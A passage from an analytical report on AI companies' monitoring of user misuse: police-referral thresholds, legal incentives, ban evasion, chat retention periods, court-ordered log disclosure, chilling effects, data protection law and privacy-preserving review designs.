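The main argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary police visit. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece, adds that a ban after a person has reviewed the chats is much stronger evidence than a keyword match. The police may also have records of earlier calls to the same address, which the company can't see. And if the company only bans the user, it may no longer be able to monitor them.

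OraCore also sets out the case against reporting users to the police. If companies report every alarming prompt, users lose privacy, the police waste time, and people may stop discussing fiction, mental illness or political anger. A wrongful report could also cause physical harm if armed officers confront someone in distress. The risk to the user is greater in a country whose police jail dissidents.

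A simple calculation shows what the two sides have to disagree about. A referral is worth making if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the user will attack, e is the chance that a referral prevents the attack, H is the harm an attack would do, and C is the harm of a wrongful referral.

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, and a referral prevents one attack in four. The company should then refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1 in 2,500, a far lower threshold than "imminent and credible" suggests. Among people at exactly that level of risk, it would wrongly report 10,000 for each attack prevented. If a referral prevents only 1 attack in 100, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100.

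These numbers are invented, but they show that the right threshold depends heavily on how often referrals work. OpenAI's figure of over 200 does not measure this. Each referral would also be less likely to prevent an attack as the number of referrals grew, because officers who received thousands of weak reports would investigate each one less thoroughly. A company could therefore lower its threshold so far that it prevented fewer attacks.

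The case for change is strongest for people whom trained reviewers already consider dangerous, because reporting them more readily would add fewer wrongful reports than having software flag more conversations. But OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it bans for violence, so outsiders can't estimate how many people the change would affect.

### The legal risk of looking

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge rely on OpenAI's staff having seen the chats. If OpenAI had never reviewed them, the survivors could still have accused it of negligence, but they would have had to argue that it should have looked. That seems harder to prove than a failure to act on something employees had read and debated. A company that reviews its logs carefully may therefore take on more legal risk than one that doesn't.

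The same problem affects laws that require companies to report only what they find. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies might avoid finding anything by running models on users' own devices, or by using encryption that lets a model process text the company can't read. Encryption already prevents Meta from detecting child abuse material in WhatsApp messages the way it does on public Facebook feeds.

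In March 2025, when de Mello Barreto was writing, US law allowed AI companies to warn the authorities in an emergency but didn't clearly require it. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. OpenAI's promises to Canada in O'Leary's letter are also voluntary. They include direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and work with the government on the referral criteria.

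Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive not to look for misuse by protecting those that review conversations and report threats in good faith. They could also require companies to keep records. De Mello Barreto compares this with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes US banks record their customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above certain amounts. A bank can't escape the duty by choosing not to look. But a worrying conversation is harder to define than an amount of money, so companies afraid of penalties would probably report many harmless users.

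### Warning other companies

The central reporting system that de Mello Barreto favours would have a precedent in Lantern, a programme technology firms use to share information about accounts that break their child safety rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* links to Lantern where it argues that stopping online predators requires coordination across many organisations.

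Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. Suppose companies exchange a list of 10,000 banned users and 3% of the bans are wrong. Without the list, each of those 300 people loses one service. If every company automatically bans everyone on the list, each of the 300 loses access to every company's service and may have to appeal to each company separately. Sharing would be safer if companies shared only serious cases, waited until the user had a chance to appeal, and treated a warning as a reason for review rather than an automatic ban. But waiting makes the warnings less useful in an emergency.

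Companies would also need to recognise the same person on different services, which would probably be at least as hard as linking accounts on a single service. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a shared list wouldn't have helped much, because the user returned to the same company.

### A trial of warning emails

The best evidence that acting on a flag can change behaviour comes from a large US academic medical centre. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which monitoring software flagged 444 employees for opening patient records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 got no email.

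| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The warned employees were about 95% less likely to repeat the violation. The difference is 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 32 to 45, calculated from the published counts), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The hospital took no disciplinary action during the trial, so the email worked without immediate punishment, although employees may well have feared it.

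The researchers write that the warned employees were "randomly selected", but they call the trial "nonrandomized" in the title and don't explain how the hospital made the selection. If managers influenced who received an email, the groups may have differed from the start. The statistical methods section also describes a test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which has nothing to do with this trial and was probably left in by mistake. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

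Such problems probably don't explain all of an effect this large, but it may not mean what it seems to. Of the repeat violations by employees who weren't warned, 96% involved the same patient as before. Much of the snooping may have been continued interest in one relative or colleague, which is probably easier to stop than a habit of reading strangers' records. Some employees may also have learned from the email that they were breaking a rule. The trial counted only repeat violations by the same employee, so it would have missed anyone who asked a colleague to look instead or borrowed a colleague's login.

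All 444 employees had already opened a record improperly, in a hospital that had monitoring software. The trial is evidence that a warning prevents repetition, but it can't show how many people the monitoring had already deterred. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, is more relevant to that question. Among employees who thought the hospital monitored their computers more closely, the intention to follow the rules depended less on how certain they thought punishment was. But the survey used a convenience sample and measured what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

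In 2023 the FBI went beyond warnings and introduced penalties for negligent searches. The penalties start with a temporary loss of access and become more severe for repeat mistakes. Their effect can't be separated from that of the FBI's other reforms, and they may have discouraged some proper searches. The hospital's email seems less likely to discourage proper use, because a nurse with a good reason for opening a record can explain it.

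### Can a ban deter someone who can open a new account?

The hospital's warning was effective partly because its employees couldn't easily return under a different identity, whereas an AI company's users often can, as Anthropic found with the model-copying networks.

Even if a ban doesn't deter people, it can still interrupt them. If an account lasts T days on average before the company bans it, and the user needs R days to return, then

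share of time with access = T / (T + R)

Once a company has banned someone, quickly recognising their next account may matter more than any other step. Suppose a user's accounts last 60 days each and the user returns after two days, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The user has access 97% of the time (60/62). If the company recognises each new account after one day, that falls to 33% (1/3). Making it harder to return also helps, but if accounts still last 60 days, the company would have to keep the user out for 120 days each time to get the same result.

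Warnings also affect users differently. An ordinary subscriber has good reason to take a warning seriously because they could lose years of saved conversations. A fraudster with hundreds of throwaway accounts may use it to work out which requests the company can detect. Someone in a violent crisis may ignore it. ChatGPT's 2,000 attempts to stop or dissuade the Tumbler Ridge shooter didn't prevent the attack, although similar messages may have helped other people whose cases never became public.

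AI companies could test warnings much as the hospital did. For minor misuse, such as a first attempt to write spam, a company could warn a randomly chosen half of flagged users and compare how many in each half do it again. It would also have to count repeat misuse on linked accounts. Otherwise, a warning that only drove people to open new accounts would look like a success.

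## What logging and review cost in privacy

Most of what an AI company logs comes from people who did nothing wrong. Keeping and reviewing these logs has five costs to privacy:

- Storing the log may breach a customer's duties of confidentiality, for example if the customer is a bank or law firm.
- Staff read private conversations.
- Courts, the police or the company itself may use the log for another purpose.
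- Someone may steal or leak it.
- People may stop asking lawful questions because they think somebody is watching.

Court rulings are public, so the evidence is strongest on how courts reuse logs. It is weakest on staff reading conversations, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many their staff open.

### How long companies keep conversations

The retention periods below come from the companies' own terms. Those for consumers are from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Those for businesses that use the models from their own software, through an API, are from OpenAI's data terms, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

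| Company | Consumer chats | Business use through the API | Flagged or reviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns saving off | 55 days | Up to 3 years for consumer chats that a person has reviewed |

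These default periods have many exceptions. Anthropic may keep consumer chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user lets it train models on them. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for 30 days for safety purposes. On its cloud platform, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and then for up to 90 days.

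Letting users decide how long their chats are kept is good for privacy but can make misuse harder to detect. An ordinary ChatGPT user who never deletes anything may leave years of medical and family questions on OpenAI's servers. A careful fraudster can delete each chat the day it ends, and OpenAI will erase the text within about a month unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it.

Anthropic may keep a flagged API request for two years instead of 30 days, and its terms don't mention earlier deletion if a reviewer dismisses the flag. The better classifier in the earlier worked example raised 93 correct and 1,000 false flags a day. After two years at that rate, the stored text would include about 68,000 cases of misuse and 730,000 legitimate conversations that had looked like misuse.

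### Contracts under which the company keeps nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, the AI company doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses once it has processed a request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the company can't review the text later or compare this week's requests with last week's. OpenAI makes customers with such contracts responsible for their own users' compliance. Its one standing exception to zero retention is for images that may show child abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

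In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule to detect misuse spread over many requests. The rule ended these contracts by default for its strongest models, and customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept the rule.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally understood the reasons, but that many in regulated industries found it difficult to use a model on those terms. When a firm lets another company store its data, it may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. The report is the clearest evidence that storing logs burdens businesses even if nobody opens them, although it comes from a company announcing a product to solve the problem.

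OpenAI took the opposite position in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep such contracts available and conceded that its existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately. Both companies have since qualified their positions:

| Company | Zero retention for its strongest models, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Available to approved customers, but OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models after written notice |
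| Anthropic | Off by default, with a temporary option for eligible customers on the Fable models, for their own internal applications |

OpenAI can replace zero retention in two ways. One keeps the customer's text encrypted and closed to human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. The other lets staff keep and read whatever the classifiers flag, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page lists the temporary option for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not for the more restricted Mythos models.

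None of this helps ordinary users. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. Large companies can negotiate over who reads their prompts, but individuals have to accept the default terms, even when they ask about a divorce or a lump in the breast.

### The New York Times case

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to indefinitely preserve chats that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement for training its models on their articles, and argued that the chats might contain evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with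 zero-retention contracts.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some data from April to September that year, which only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The long retention therefore reduced users' privacy without helping to detect misuse, because OpenAI's misuse investigators couldn't search the stored data.

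The publishers also wanted to read chats, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Wang found the company had failed to explain the privacy risk, given a protective order limiting use of the material. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

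OpenAI had proposed searching for chats involving the publishers' work and producing only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the courts rejected this too. A search would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to do it. Removing names also protects users only partly, because someone who pastes in a CV or describes a dispute with a named neighbour puts identifying details in the chat itself.

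*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, so the sample of 20 million is at most about 0.1% of them. That is still a great many private conversations for opposing lawyers to hold.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The main copyright dispute was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). An AI company that deletes logs to protect its users may later have to convince a judge that it wasn't destroying evidence.

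### Police demands

The police can also demand chat records. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from particular prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. The prompts were harmless. OpenAI provided some data, but investigators seem to have identified their suspect by other means.

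That warrant had a narrow target and a serious purpose, but the same method would work for police who want to know who asked about an abortion or a protest. A company can hand over only what it still has, so short retention periods protect people from demands that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy.

OpenAI counted 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, which suggests that such requests are still rare compared with its number of users. The count doesn't show how many people each request concerned or how much of their history OpenAI disclosed.

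### Strangers reading, and leaks

In its notice about human review, Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off saved activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public. If a reviewer has read a chat, deleting it from the account doesn't delete Google's copy.

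Anthropic is stricter because it blocks staff from reading chats by default. For its strongest models, it also records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Outsiders would need to know how often staff access chats to judge how much difference these rules make.

Leaks are easier to document. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, and it isn't clear whether anyone else had copied the data. These were ordinary operating logs, so the case shows the danger of any large store of chats. A leak of flagged conversations would be smaller but more damaging, because it would concentrate the confessions, threats and fantasies that people least want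 others to read.

### Do people ask less when they think someone is watching?

The best-known studies use the same event, Edward Snowden's disclosure in June 2013 of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the disclosure. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the earlier upward trend reversed. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) examined Google searches in 41 countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government also fell, but only by a few per cent.

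Neither study could randomly assign people to be watched, so interest in terrorism may have been falling anyway, though the timing of the sudden drop makes that a weak explanation. The larger problem is that the results may not fully apply to AI companies, because readers in 2013 feared a government that could put them on a watch list, while a ChatGPT user mostly risks a warning or a ban. But a chatbot conversation reveals more than a visit to an encyclopedia page, and OpenAI now publicises its referrals to the police.

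Even a small drop in sensitive conversations could affect many people. Suppose 100,000 of a million daily conversations are lawful but touch on drugs, security, sex or mental illness. A 3% drop would mean 3,000 fewer of these conversations a day, and a 25% drop would mean 25,000 fewer. Some of the unasked questions would be trivial, but one might be from a teenager who wants to know whether an overdose is dangerous.

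Chatbot use keeps growing, which suggests that logging hasn't scared many people away altogether, but this growth doesn't show which questions they avoid asking. An AI company could find out by showing a random group of users a clear notice about human review and comparing how often they and other users raise sensitive subjects. FBI officials feared that audits had discouraged proper searches in the same way, but nobody had measured the effect there either.

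### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose, use no more than that purpose needs, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It doesn't set a number of days for keeping chat logs. The company also needs a legal basis for processing the data. Google's basis for detecting abuse of Gemini is "legitimate interests", which means the processing must be necessary for a genuine interest that users' rights don't outweigh.

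Necessity is the hardest part of this test, because processing usually isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. If OpenAI's new way of checking conversations without reading them proves as effective as central storage, other companies will find it harder to justify central storage in Europe. Until someone publishes detection rates for both methods, a regulator would have to rely largely on what the companies claim.

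The rules on emergencies are looser. The GDPR allows disclosure to protect someone's life, and the US Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose the content of messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. South Korea's privacy law has a similar exception for urgent threats to life or safety. Writing about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a Korean lawyer warned that whether a case was urgent enough could be disputed, so companies risk a negligence claim if they don't report it and a privacy claim if they do (정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*).

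### Designs that expose less

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer business customers software that reviews their conversations without the AI company's staff reading them. OpenAI began introducing its version, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September 2026, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's with the customer holding the only keys. The software compares related conversations and sends OpenAI an alert that gives only a category and a severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can also keep the log in the customer's cloud account, but it sends the flags to the customer.

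Anthropic's design works well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to catch both, but it works badly if the customer is the culprit. If Larkfield Messaging were a front for fraudsters, a flag about forty fake bank messages would go to the people who had ordered them. OpenAI would receive an alert and could suspend the account, but it couldn't check whether the alert was right unless Larkfield chose to share the text. An honest security firm would probably share its client's written consent. A refusal would be weak evidence of misuse, since a law firm might have to refuse too.

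Someone still has to review the false flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A bank may judge its own employees' requests better than Anthropic could, but its reviewers will see only the bank's cases and may not recognise an attack that has already hit other firms.

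Companies can also study patterns without identities. Clio's summaries of clusters do this, at the cost of dropping the small clusters in which a lone attacker would appear. For one of its most capable models, Google creates "anonymized shingles" from logged text. In the usual form of this technique, software breaks a text into short overlapping runs of words and compares the runs. "Ask each customer for a passcode" contains four runs of three words:

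- ask each customer
- each customer for
- customer for a
- for a passcode

If someone changes "each" to "every", only the last two runs still match. "Get people to text us the code" matches none of the runs. The method can find the same prompt sent from hundreds of accounts, but it misses a user who rephrases each request.

Another approach hides the user's identity from the reviewer until a second person approves revealing it. Google does part of this by disconnecting chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. The reviewer can still judge the request, and is less able to snoop on an acquaintance. But the text may name its author, and approval takes too long if someone is threatening to kill a relative tonight. If a new code replaces the user's name in every conversation, the reviewer also can't tell that the same person wrote fake bank messages on nine different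 nights. Keeping one code for each user solves that, but makes it easier to work out who the person is.

The strictest designs process conversations in hardware that the operator can't inspect. The processor encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. It also issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and the user's device sends the user's text only if that program matches a published one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way and deletes the data after answering.

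A company could run a misuse classifier inside such hardware and let out only an alert. But it couldn't then open the conversation to check the alert, and it wouldn't discover harms that the program wasn't written to report. Publishing the program also helps attackers study it. And researchers have extracted secrets from several such processors, often with physical access to the machine.

A company has to store something to connect requests made on different days, whichever design it chooses. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), made this point about OpenAI's system and said the companies disagree over who holds the evidence. Anthropic's original policy was to keep enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI keeps the alert and leaves the case with the customer.

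### A 30-day log and a three-month delay

Keeping most text for 30 days and flagged text for longer is a compromise that works less well when harm takes months to emerge, because relevant text that wasn't flagged will already have been deleted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 API accounts each use a model once to prepare a fraud, and that victims complain 90 days later. Classifiers flag 40 of the accounts in the first month, and the company keeps their text for two years. It deletes the text from the other 60 after 30 days. When the complaints arrive, the investigator needs to reconstruct the misuse that discovery missed, but has records only for the 40 accounts the company already knew about.

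Real delays vary. If they average 90 days and follow an exponential distribution, the share of complaints that arrive within D days is 1 − e^(−D/90). In this distribution, short delays are common and a few are very long. The last column assumes a million conversations a day.

| Text kept for | Unflagged cases still in the log when the complaint arrives | All cases with a record | Conversations in storage |
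|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 of 60 | 57 of 100 | 30 million |
| 90 days | 38 of 60 | 78 of 100 | 90 million |
| 180 days | 52 of 60 | 92 of 100 | 180 million |
| 365 days | 59 of 60 | 99 of 100 | 365 million |

Extending retention from 30 days to 90 recovers 21 more cases and stores 60 million more conversations, while extending it from 180 days to a year recovers only 7 more cases and stores another 185 million. Under these assumptions, three to six months would be much easier to defend than a year, but a company would need its own data on delays to choose well.

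A 30-day log is more useful against people who keep misusing the system. If an account sends ten fraudulent requests a day for 90 days and the first complaint arrives at the end of that period, the log still contains the last 300 of its 900 requests. That is probably enough to ban the account, but not to warn the people it targeted in the first two months.

A company could also keep a small part of each entry for longer. In the Larkfield case, it could delete the messages after 30 days and keep a scrambled version of the forty phone numbers for a year. If a bank later reported one of those numbers, software could scramble it the same way and look for a match. The scrambling would need a secret key, because without one anyone could try every possible phone number until one matched. A match would give the company the account and the date, but not the user's request. The company would find no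 match if the fraudster had added the numbers after leaving the app.
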